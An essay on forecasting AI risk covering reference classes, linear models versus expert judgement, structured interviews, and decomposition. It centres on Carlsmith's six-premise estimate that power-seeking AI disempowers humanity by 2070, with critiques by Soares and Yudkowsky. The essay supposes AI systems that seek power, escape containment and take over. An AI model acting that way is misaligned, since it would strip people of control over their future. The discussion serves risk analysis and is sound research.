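If AGI by Davidson's definition does not exist at the end of 2026, the calendar version will have 70 failed years and ten to go, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 10/379, or 2.6%. This estimate has fallen despite six years of extraordinary progress in AI, because the method only counts the years that have passed without AGI. Davidson acknowledged this limitation. In 2021 he thought it made his short-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but today it probably makes them too low.

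The computing version responds to progress. In 2020 the largest training run, for OpenAI's GPT-3, cost around $4.6 million. Davidson's conservative assumption was that the largest run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and his aggressive one was $100 billion. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending passed the conservative figure thirteen years early. In one of Davidson's central cases, replacing the conservative assumption with the aggressive one raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 13%. But each past increase in computing that didn't produce AGI counts as a failure and lowers the estimate, so an update also depends on how much growth is left.

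### The case that AI extinction has no reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no reference class can support a probability of extinction from AI. They accept that choosing a class always involves intuition, and call the difference between AI and other cases "a matter of degree, not kind". They judge a reference class by how closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. For coin tosses the match is nearly perfect. For car accidents, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The match is weaker for political events, and weaker still for extinction from AI. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control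 of it.

They contrast this with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause human extinction either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become less frequent as their energy rises. Because the system is purely physical, astronomers can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record, and separately estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

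Freitas-Groff tried much the same thing with AI, and his attempt supports their point. He took a database of AI incidents, fitted several curves to the number of deaths and extended them to 8 billion. Normal curves gave an annual probability of zero. Pareto curves, which allow for far more extreme events, gave up to about 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and the database held at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed anyone. Physics gives astronomers a reason to extend their curve, but we have no comparable reason to think that deaths from malfunctioning machines lie on the same curve as a takeover.

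Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, is more optimistic about finding base rates for unusual events. According to Good Judgment's summary, *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, he advises forecasters to search creatively for comparisons because nothing is completely unique. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Greece leaving the euro, which had no precedent in 2015 but belonged to classes such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. They reply that a Greek exit was far less unusual than extinction from AI.

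The evidence for Tetlock's advice to search creatively for comparisons has the same limits as the superforecasters' record. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the forecasting questions behind it generally concerned events less than a year away, so they cannot show that the advice works for a rare and distant event.

Tetlock and his critics agree that uniqueness comes in degrees, so the practical question is how much weight to give a loose comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with governments, which they think need a justification that reasonable people can accept before imposing burdens on anyone. They don't object to companies or academics forecasting events without close precedent. A private reader can start from a weak base rate, as long as she remembers how weak it is.

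### Picking the class that suits

Someone who thinks AI is safe can cite the inventions that people feared and survived, while someone who thinks it is dangerous can cite the extinction of the mammoths. Forecasters call this exchange "reference-class tennis". The choice of reference class largely determines the answer, since Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean for newly capable species is more than a thousand times his mean for other extinction threats.

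People can choose different reference classes in good faith. Someone who sees AI as a tool will naturally compare it with other tools, while someone who sees it as an agent with goals will compare it with other agents. Their original disagreement then becomes a disagreement about which class to use, and past frequencies cannot settle it.

Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but not fatal. He says some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of rates can still suggest a reasonable range. But that range is only as good as the list of classes, which he drew up alone. His better point is that the exercise shows what someone has to believe to reach a given number. In his figures, a high estimate of extinction risk depends heavily on the comparison with species, so it is worth debating whether AI resembles a species.

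Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that people use "outside view" too loosely. The term originally meant forecasting from the statistics of similar past cases, but he found people, including himself, using it for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His lists of things people call the outside view and the inside view both include the same well-known model of AI timelines. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class.

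Calling these other methods "the outside view" is harmful because it gives them the good reputation of reference classes. Someone who says that an AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset or just a feeling that the idea is weird. Kokotajlo thinks each method has its uses, but he wants people to name the one they are using. By his standard, Geoffrey Hinton's adjustment toward his colleagues' opinions is deference, and many comparisons between AI and past events are analogies, because a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance. A useful test is whether AI differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. If it does, the comparison is an analogy, as is true of most of the classes in Freitas-Groff's table.

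### Rules for using weak classes

A forecaster is less able to pick a convenient answer if she writes down her reference classes, her reasons for choosing them and their weights before she looks up any rates. This helps only partly, because everyone already knows some of the rates, such as that humanity has survived every invention so far. It works better if a sceptic and a worried person each contribute classes and neither can veto the other's.

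A forecaster should use several reference classes but count near-duplicates as one. Freitas-Groff reduces the weight on overlapping estimates because five versions of the megafauna record would otherwise outweigh everything else. The forecaster should report the lowest and highest rates and how she averaged them, since a reader learns much more from "between 0.005% and 7%, depending on the class" than from "about 4%".

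Finally, she should shrink the intuition less toward the base rate when the classes disagree. Disagreement makes the base rate more uncertain, and the intuition's weight depends on how its likely error compares with that uncertainty. Suppose an expert says 50%, the base rate is 2%, and the expert's typical error in log-odds is 2, so his odds are typically wrong by a factor of about seven. If the classes agree closely and the uncertainty around the base rate is only 1, his intuition gets a weight of 0.2 and the estimate is 4.3%. If the uncertainty is 3, roughly the spread of the five arithmetic means in Freitas-Groff's table, the weight is 0.69 and the estimate is 23%.

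When the reference classes give widely different base rates, the base rate is a worse guide, and the estimate depends more on an intuition that nobody has checked. The expert is no more reliable than before, so the forecaster should attach a wide range to the estimate. Someone who wants to protect an intuition could also exploit this rule by adding far-fetched classes until the rates differed enough. Fixing the list of classes in advance makes that harder.

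## Letting experts choose the cues and a formula combine them

When reference classes disagree, a forecast about AI depends more on an expert's intuition. The expert forms that intuition by noticing the signs that matter, called cues, and combining them into a judgment. Psychologists have found that experts are much better at noticing cues than at combining them, so one procedure has the expert choose and score the cues and then uses a formula to combine them.

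### Clinical and statistical prediction

This research goes back to *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl called a prediction clinical if a person studies the case and forms a judgement, and statistical if it comes from applying a fixed rule to the facts of the case. He reviewed roughly 20 studies that compared the two. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Robyn Dawes, 1972) reports that the rule won or tied every time. Psychologists had expected the statistics to set a minimum standard that clinicians would beat.

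In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing rules with clinicians and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, caution that these results come from medicine and psychology and may not carry over to subjects such as weather or share prices. For hiring and university admissions, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found that predictions were consistently less accurate when people combined the information in their heads than when a formula combined it.

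Dawes points out that in the studies he reviewed, the person and the rule worked from the same facts, which had already been turned into numbers. The comparisons therefore left out anything uncoded that a clinician might notice when meeting a patient.

### Weights that nobody fitted to outcomes

The usual rule is a linear model, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model proper if its weights are chosen to fit known outcomes as closely as possible. He reports that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. A formula with four cues could therefore need 60 to 80 past cases, but there have been no AI takeovers to fit the weights to.

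An improper linear model gets its weights some other way, such as by using judgement, picking them at random or making them all equal. One of Dawes's examples predicts how happy a couple is from how often they have sex minus how often they argue. Among 42 couples in Missouri, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, compared with two of the 30 happy ones.

Judgemental bootstrapping estimates how much weight an expert gives each cue, which she may not know herself. A researcher shows her many cases, records her judgements, finds the weights that best reproduce them, and then uses a formula with those weights in her place. The researcher doesn't need to know how the cases turned out, yet the formula usually predicts better than the expert it copies. When 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, the formula copying each student predicted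 better than that student did. For 26 of 29 clinical psychologists, the formula was better than the psychologist at telling neurotic patients from psychotic ones.

Dawes's first explanation was that a model keeps an expert's sound principles and drops the effects of her headaches and boredom. Then he asked a research assistant to build models with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each cue in advance, so that higher college grades, for instance, always raised a student's score. They made 10,000 such models for each set of data, and the results surprised him. These are the correlations between predictions and outcomes:

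| Outcome predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

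Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, and equal weights beat both. So the benefit of bootstrapping can't come mainly from capturing an expert's sense of how much each cue matters.

The last row looks the most dramatic but has the weakest support. It compares an admissions committee at the University of Oregon with a formula that used a test score, college grades and how selective the college was. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could compare its ratings with later outcomes for only 23 of the 111 students. With so few cases, the committee's correlation of .19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.24 to .56, so the committee might have predicted as well as equal weights did. The grade predictions are firmer evidence because they cover 90 students and 121 judges in total.

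Dawes knew of one published case in which bootstrapping failed. Forty-three bank loan officers tried to identify which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers got 74% right and the models of their judgments got 72%. When another researcher rescaled the financial figures, some of which had a few extreme values, most of the models beat the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

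### Why rough weights are good enough

Suppose two forecasters use the same two cues, x and y, but disagree about which matters more. One scores cases as x + 2y and the other as 2x + y. If x and y vary by the same amount and are unrelated, the two scores still correlate at .80, so they rank most cases similarly. If x and y correlate at .5, the correlation between the scores rises to .93. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum, because accuracy falls very little as the weights move away from the best ones. But if x tends to be low where y is high, with a correlation of −.5, the scores correlate at only .50, and the choice of weights matters a good deal.

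Adding cues also makes weak evidence stronger. If k cues each have a correlation of v with the outcome and c with one another, the correlation of their sum with the outcome is

k × v / √(k + k(k − 1)c).

Four cues with v = .3 and c = .2 together reach .47.

An expert loses much of this advantage by weighing the cues differently from one case to the next. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, set out an equation that separates this inconsistency from a lack of knowledge. A judge's accuracy, as a correlation, is

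G × E × S + C × √(1 − S²) × √(1 − E²).

E is how well the best-weighted cues predict the outcome, and G is how closely the judge's weighting agrees with the best one. S is how consistently she applies her own weighting, and C measures whether her departures from that weighting predict any of the outcome that the weighted cues miss. Replacing her with a model of herself sets S to 1, which removes the second term and leaves G × E.

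Suppose E is .6, G is .8 and S is .7. Without extra insight, the judge's accuracy would be .34, while a model of her judgments would reach .48. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average C of .08, which would raise her accuracy only to .38. She would need a C above .25 to beat the model. An AI expert who objects that a formula misses her deeper understanding is claiming a high C, and only outcomes could show whether she has it.

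Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested the effect of inconsistency on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had scored each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the same seven scores using random weights, either keeping one set of weights for every candidate or drawing a new set for each. The table shows how well each method predicted supervisors' later ratings:

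| Sample | Psychologists | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for all | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company | .17 | .09 | .18 | .19 |
| Food retailer, 1980s | .16 | .16 | .34 | .33 |
| Food retailer, 1990s | .13 | .12 | .24 | .22 |

At the food retailer, the psychologists did little better than someone who changed the weights at random for every candidate. Using the same weights for every candidate, whatever they were, roughly doubled the accuracy. Some of the apparent inconsistency may be disagreement between psychologists, since each sample pools ratings from more than 20 of them, and each may have weighted the qualities consistently. Either way, the formula worked only because the psychologists had scored the seven qualities well.

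In a study of Hodgkin's disease, experts chose good cues but misread them. According to Dawes, doctors coded features of 193 patients' biopsies and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the survival times could predict survival from the features the doctors had coded. Kaufmann and Wittmann's data include what appears to be the same task, and a model of the doctors' judgments did no better than the doctors. Making the judgments consistent didn't help, apparently because the doctors didn't know whether each feature pointed to longer or shorter survival, or how strongly. Learning that required data on how long patients lived. AI experts may likewise be looking at the right features of AI development and misjudging what they imply.

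### How much accuracy a formula adds

Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies of bootstrapping, covering 52 judgement tasks. Replacing people with models of their judgements raised the correlation with outcomes by an average of .07 (95% confidence interval .01 to .13). The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, though the interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, so there may be no gain for them. The models failed to beat the judges in 10 of the 52 tasks.

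Measurement error makes every correlation look weaker than it is. When Kaufmann and Wittmann correct for it, the average gain rises to .23, and experts now benefit slightly more than novices. But the corrected analysis uses fewer studies, and they advise against comparing the two sets of results directly. The evidence supports some gain from bootstrapping, but the size of that gain for experts is very uncertain.

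Bootstrapping added nothing in four tasks of forecasting temperature and rainfall. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, so they may already use their cues consistently. Forecasters of long-run AI outcomes get no such feedback, which is a reason to expect a formula to help them more.

In medicine, formulas now compare less favourably with expert judgment than they did in Meehl's day. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with models at predicting how patients would fare. One measure was discrimination, the ability to tell patients who will have some outcome from those who won't. It is usually scored as the chance that, given one patient of each kind, a method assigns the higher risk to the one who will have the outcome, so 0.5 is no better than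 guessing. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and 58 showed no significant difference.

The models were better calibrated, though only four studies compared calibration. A method is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. The review also rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, so it can't overturn the earlier findings. One explanation for the different results is that doctors at the bedside can see things that the model's inputs leave out, whereas Meehl's successors gave both sides the same inputs.

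### Outcomes that nobody can measure

Dawes thought improper models could help even where nobody can measure success. His example is an admissions committee that wants students who will achieve "professional self-actualization". Nobody has a precise definition of this, and even with one, the committee would have to wait at least 20 years after the students' doctorates to see who had achieved it. But the committee can be fairly confident that intelligence, past accomplishment and a talent for impressing colleagues all help, and it has test scores, grades and letters of recommendation to represent them. Dawes suggests adding the three together instead of relying on unaided intuition.

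All his evidence comes from outcomes that somebody measured, usually within a few years. He accepts that results could differ for distant outcomes but sees no reason to expect it. People already combine cues worse than formulas do at short range, so they would do better at long range only if formulas deteriorated much faster. That might happen with AI, because a formula keeps counting each cue in the same direction, and a change in the technology could reverse what one of them predicts. An attentive expert might notice this and adjust, though she might also see reversals that aren't there.

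Dawes's best example of a formula settling a dispute without outcome data involves the Denver police. In 1974 the department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets with hollow-point bullets, which the police chief said were more likely to stop an attacker from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that hollow-point bullets caused worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets, so politicians ended up debating ballistics and ballistics experts got drawn into social policy.

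The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should do from the question of how well each bullet did it. The policymakers named three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those criteria without choosing one. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet with the best total was better at stopping an attacker than the one in use, and less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

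The choice of weights mattered less here than it may seem, because the chosen bullet beat the old one on every criterion and would have scored higher under any positive weights. All but eight of the available bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any such weighting would have led to one of those eight. The gain came from rating every option on every criterion, which showed that a bullet could be more effective without being more harmful. Advocates who argued over whole bullets had missed this. The same approach could help in disputes over AI policy, where people often defend or attack a proposal as a whole.

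### Scoring AI laboratories

Suppose a regulator wants to know which of four AI laboratories to inspect first for the risk of losing control of a system. Experts score each from 1 to 5 on four cues, with higher scores meaning more danger. The cues are how much research its models do without human review, how weakly it contains them, how little it tests them before release, and how freely it publishes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The laboratories and scores are invented:

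| Laboratory | Unreviewed research | Weak containment | Little testing | Open release | Total | Total if open release reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 17 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The regulator should inspect B first and D last. Doubling the weight of any one cue leaves B at the top and D at the bottom, so experts who disagree about the weights can still agree on where to start. Before adding the scores, the regulator should divide each cue's scores by their spread, because otherwise cues whose scores vary more will count for more. Doing so doesn't change the order in this example.

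Experts sometimes disagree about the direction of a cue. Some think publishing a model's weights is dangerous because nobody can recall them, while others think it makes AI safer because outsiders can find the flaws. The last column shows the ranking with that cue reversed, which moves A to the top and C from third place to last. Dawes's results all depend on someone knowing the direction of every cue, as everybody does for the cues used to assess graduate students. In AI, people also dispute whether faster progress in one country makes the world safer, and whether some safety research mainly helps companies build stronger systems. We can use a formula to find out whether such a dispute changes the ranking, but not to settle it.

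Cues can also interact. Weak containment, for example, matters much more if a laboratory's models are capable. Dawes found in simulations that a simple sum works fairly well despite this kind of interaction, as long as more of a cue never makes things better. A sum works badly when one cue reverses the effect of another. For instance, reliably following orders makes an AI safer under a careful operator but more dangerous under someone planning a coup. A chain of conditional probabilities can represent this better.

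#### A single event with nothing to rank

It is harder to use this method to judge whether AI will ever take control of the world than to choose which laboratory to inspect. Dawes defended his use of correlations by pointing out that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, which requires only a good ranking. A single unprecedented event has nothing to be ranked against. An expert could score the present world at 15 out of 20 for danger, but we couldn't interpret that score without knowing what happened to other worlds that scored 10 or 18.

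The score is also not a probability. The ranking would be the same whether the four laboratories had risks of 20%, 30%, 15% and 2% or a hundredth of each. Dividing every forecast by a hundred doesn't change the forecasts' correlation with outcomes, so studies that compare correlations cannot show whether forecasts are too high overall. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about this overall level. Medical models can be well calibrated because their designers know what happened to earlier patients.

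Bootstrapping partly solves this problem. A researcher could write 80 short descriptions of possible futures that differ in, say, the speed of AI progress and the strength of oversight, and ask an expert for the probability of a takeover in each. A formula fitted to the answers would give a probability for the future that looks most like ours. It would smooth out random variation in the expert's judgement but keep his stable errors, such as overestimating the risk tenfold in every future, so critics would be right to call its output his own intuition expressed in numbers.

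Meehl himself recognised that one fact can override a formula. A rule might predict very well who will go to the cinema on a given evening, but anyone who knows that a man has just broken his leg should ignore it. Yu and Kuncel argue that experts lose more by making unwarranted exceptions than they gain from the real ones, which are rare by definition. That is a good reason to distrust exceptions in hiring, where a psychologist sees hundreds of candidates, but it applies less clearly to AI. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly regard this as an exception that makes the history of earlier technologies irrelevant, and nobody has a set of similar cases to show how often such claims turn out to be right.

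### Holding intuition back until the parts are scored

Kahneman found a place for intuition alongside the formula while serving in the Israeli army in 1956. The army interviewed recruits to predict how well they would do in combat, but the interviewers' overall impressions were almost useless. Inspired by Meehl, Kahneman chose six traits, including sense of duty, sociability and punctuality, and wrote factual questions about each. Interviewers had to score one trait before moving on to the next, so that a good first impression wouldn't influence the later scores. The sum of the six scores would then predict the recruit's performance.

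The interviewers rebelled at having no room for their own judgement. As a compromise, Kahneman told them to finish the scoring, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give one more score from 1 to 5 (Batista, 2021, *Daniel Kahneman on Conducting Better Interviews*). The closed-eyes score did as well as the sum of the six trait scores, and both were much more accurate than the old impressions. Kahneman gave the two equal weight in the final formula. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) reports that this combination predicted best of all.

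So the delayed intuition added accuracy, but they don't report how much. If two scores are equally accurate, averaging them multiplies their accuracy by √(2/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between them. The six scores an interviewer has just written down will probably influence the intuition, so r is likely to be high. If both scores have an accuracy of .30, their average reaches .34 when r is .6 and .31 when r is .9.

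The army case also doesn't show that the delay itself improved the interviewers' intuition, because Kahneman changed the questions at the same time, which gave the interviewers better information. But other evidence also supports keeping the intuitive score. *Making decisions from an interview* (2000), which draws on a large database of structured interviews, found that a formula combining the separate ratings was more accurate than the interviewers' overall judgement, and that using both was more accurate still.

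Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned the army's method into a procedure for company boards called the mediating assessments protocol. A board considering an acquisition first lists the few things that matter, such as the quality of the other company's managers. Separate people rate each one on the evidence, without being influenced by the other ratings. The board then reviews the ratings one at a time, and its members hold back any opinion of the whole deal until they finish. Kahneman told the Washington Post that an essential purpose was "to delay intuition".

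The protocol departs from the research behind it by leaving out the formula. Its designers advise against giving the ratings explicit weights, partly because executives reject anything that mechanical. The board discusses the ratings and votes, so its members can still weigh them differently every time, which is the weakness identified by Dawes and by Yu and Kuncel. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol told the designers that it had improved several decisions, but they concede that measuring its effects will take years.

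Batista quotes Kahneman giving stricter advice to a manager who hires alone. He tells her to add up the six scores, skip the closed-eyes judgement and hire whoever has the highest total, even if she likes someone else better. In the army, the interviewer's intuition was one number in a formula that somebody else applied, whereas a manager who makes the final decision could let her intuition override all the scores.

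Someone judging AI risk alone is in the manager's position, and has no scores from past cases to restrain her. She can at least write down her score for each cue before estimating an overall probability, then record that too. If the probability is far from what the scores suggest, she should be able to name the cue she left out or the interaction between cues that the sum can't represent. A panel can go further by having one group score the cues and another apply the formula, as in Denver. The panel could learn only from questions that resolve whether its delayed intuition deserves half the weight, as it did in the army.

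## Splitting a forecast into explicit steps

Adding up cue scores can show which laboratory is the most dangerous, but it gives no probability that any of them will lose control of a system. A forecaster who wants a probability can split the event into conditions that must all hold, estimate each one and multiply. Forecasters call this decomposition. For three conditions,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

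The equation is always true, but each probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps. To estimate the third, the forecaster supposes that A and B have happened and asks how likely C would be then. She then compares the product with the figure she would have given for the whole event directly. If the two differ, she revises whichever has the weaker grounds. That may be the direct figure, if she overlooked a condition, or the product, if she left out a way for the event to happen.

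### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known decomposition of AI risk comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it is that people will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He had in mind systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Each of his probabilities assumes that the premises above it are true:

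| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
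| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. People could survive such an event, so his 5% is not comparable with the 2022 tournament's figures for extinction.

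Carlsmith gives reasons for most of the numbers, so a critic can object to one without rejecting the whole forecast. His 20% doubt about incentives, for example, comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do the work that seems to need a planning agent. He put the fifth premise at only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity. Readers can also substitute their own figures. Someone who is certain that such systems will be possible by 2070 can change the first premise to 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. But she should then reconsider the other premises, since earlier arrival would leave less time to make the systems safe.

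He calls the estimate unstable. When he used low and high figures for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been considering. He had also tried to allow for mostly discussing AI with people who worry about it, so his 5%, like Hinton's 10% to 20%, already includes an adjustment. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% without giving new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot trace that figure to its parts as they can the earlier one.

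### When splitting makes estimates more accurate

Psychologists have tested decomposition mainly on estimates of quantities, such as how much of a product a country uses in a year. In experiments published in 1988, Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people different amounts of help with such estimates. Those who received a full list of steps and a rule for combining them were more accurate and more consistent than those who received less help. MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that decomposition helped when the quantity was extreme and people knew little about it, but otherwise often made estimates worse.

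The way errors multiply explains both results. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10. If a forecaster splits it into three steps, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or 3.3. If all three errors go in the same direction, the factor is 8. If each step is typically wrong by a factor of 5, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 16 even with independent errors, so the direct guess is better. Splitting therefore helps when people know the parts considerably better than the whole.

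Direct guesses about a takeover by 2070 are poor, which favours decomposition, but it is far from clear that anyone knows the parts much better. Carlsmith's third premise concerns how difficult it will be to build systems that behave safely in practice, and he says he finds this hard even to think about. The experiments offer little guidance on a chain of conditional probabilities about an unprecedented event, because they tested estimates of quantities and used questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

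In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who has used decomposition for his own decisions, makes a more practical case for it. He observes that people commonly estimate what share of potential customers will buy by estimating the share who get through each step. He says this works much better than guessing the final share, though he gives no figures. A company can count the people who pass each step and correct its estimates within weeks, but nobody can do that for Carlsmith's premises.

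### Why long chains tend to give small numbers

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which implies at most about a 2% chance overall. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's original numbers then implied at most a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him 74%.

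In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, used this case to argue that nobody should reason this way. He had often seen people use long chains of stages to make an event look improbable, and he thinks they make three mistakes. When they estimate the later stages, they don't update enough on the earlier ones having happened. They leave out other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make the product as small as they like.

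If an event given a 2% chance happens, that does not prove the forecast wrong. The figure for the last two stages is better evidence against Silver's method, because a candidate who has won four contests has shown that he is good at winning them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 90%, and a 90% chance that he is weak and passes each with probability 45%. His chance of passing the first stage is about 50%. Using 50% for every stage gives him a 1.6% chance of passing all six, but the correct figure is 6%. After four successes he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 59%, compared with the 25% that two 50% estimates would give. The conditional probability of passing rises from 50% at the first stage to 80% at the sixth, and a forecaster who dislikes sounding overconfident will be reluctant to write 80%.

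Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen those steps succeed, and to account for what he would learn from that.

#### Soares against Carlsmith

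In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares applied the argument to AI. He argued that if a forecaster tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the product of the probabilities will tend toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had published a three-step version of his argument in an appendix, and Soares found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between those two figures.

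The coincidence is weak evidence. Carlsmith did not put every premise near 50%, and he argued for the figures he chose. His three-step version, 65% × 35% × 20%, also comes to about 5%. If the result depended mainly on the number of steps, using fewer steps should have given a higher figure. But this is a weak defence, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent.

Soares tried both versions on himself and got 77% with three premises (85%, 95% and 95%) and 69% with six. He took the difference as a sign that he had not fully escaped the bias. The eight-point drop is modest, though it comes from one person who knew about the effect and was trying to resist it. It is also much smaller than the gap between 69% and 5%, most of which comes from disagreement about AI, such as whether a system could do a trillion dollars of damage without being capable of killing everyone. Soares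 thinks very few systems would fall in that range.

Carlsmith partly agreed on this point. He told Soares he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise, because a world that has suffered that much damage from AI may be close to losing control altogether. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would by itself bring his total to 10%, about where he put it in 2022, though he has not said that this was why his estimate changed.

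Soares and Carlsmith disagree more about how strongly the premises are connected. Soares expects an underlying force to connect them, so that if the first few come true, the rest probably will too. Carlsmith answers that the difficulty of making AI safe, the date when powerful AI arrives and the quality of society's response seem largely independent. But he accepts that if events bear out a pessimist like Yudkowsky on the early premises, that is a reason to trust the pessimist's judgement on the later ones. How far to raise the later probabilities then depends on how much of the pessimist's view the early premises test, which neither Soares nor Carlsmith quantifies.

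#### Which side gets the conditions

Soares also applied the method to survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity needs three things to survive until 2070: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone trying to be moderate might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not Soares's own estimates. He used them to show that moderate probabilities produce a low risk if catastrophe needs many conditions and a high risk if survival does.

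Carlsmith replied that survival does not strictly need all three. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if all three hold and a 50% chance if any of them fails. The probability of survival is then 0.225 × 95% + 0.775 × 50%, or about 60%. The product of 22.5% covers one route to survival and is an upper bound only if no other route exists. Carlsmith's 5% similarly covers one route to catastrophe, and he says it is a lower bound. He added a percentage point or two for other routes, such as people building a system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

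*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint about what counts as success. Carlsmith asks whether a catastrophe happens, but the reviewer would ask whether humanity reaches a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The reviewer's question makes people list what has to go right.

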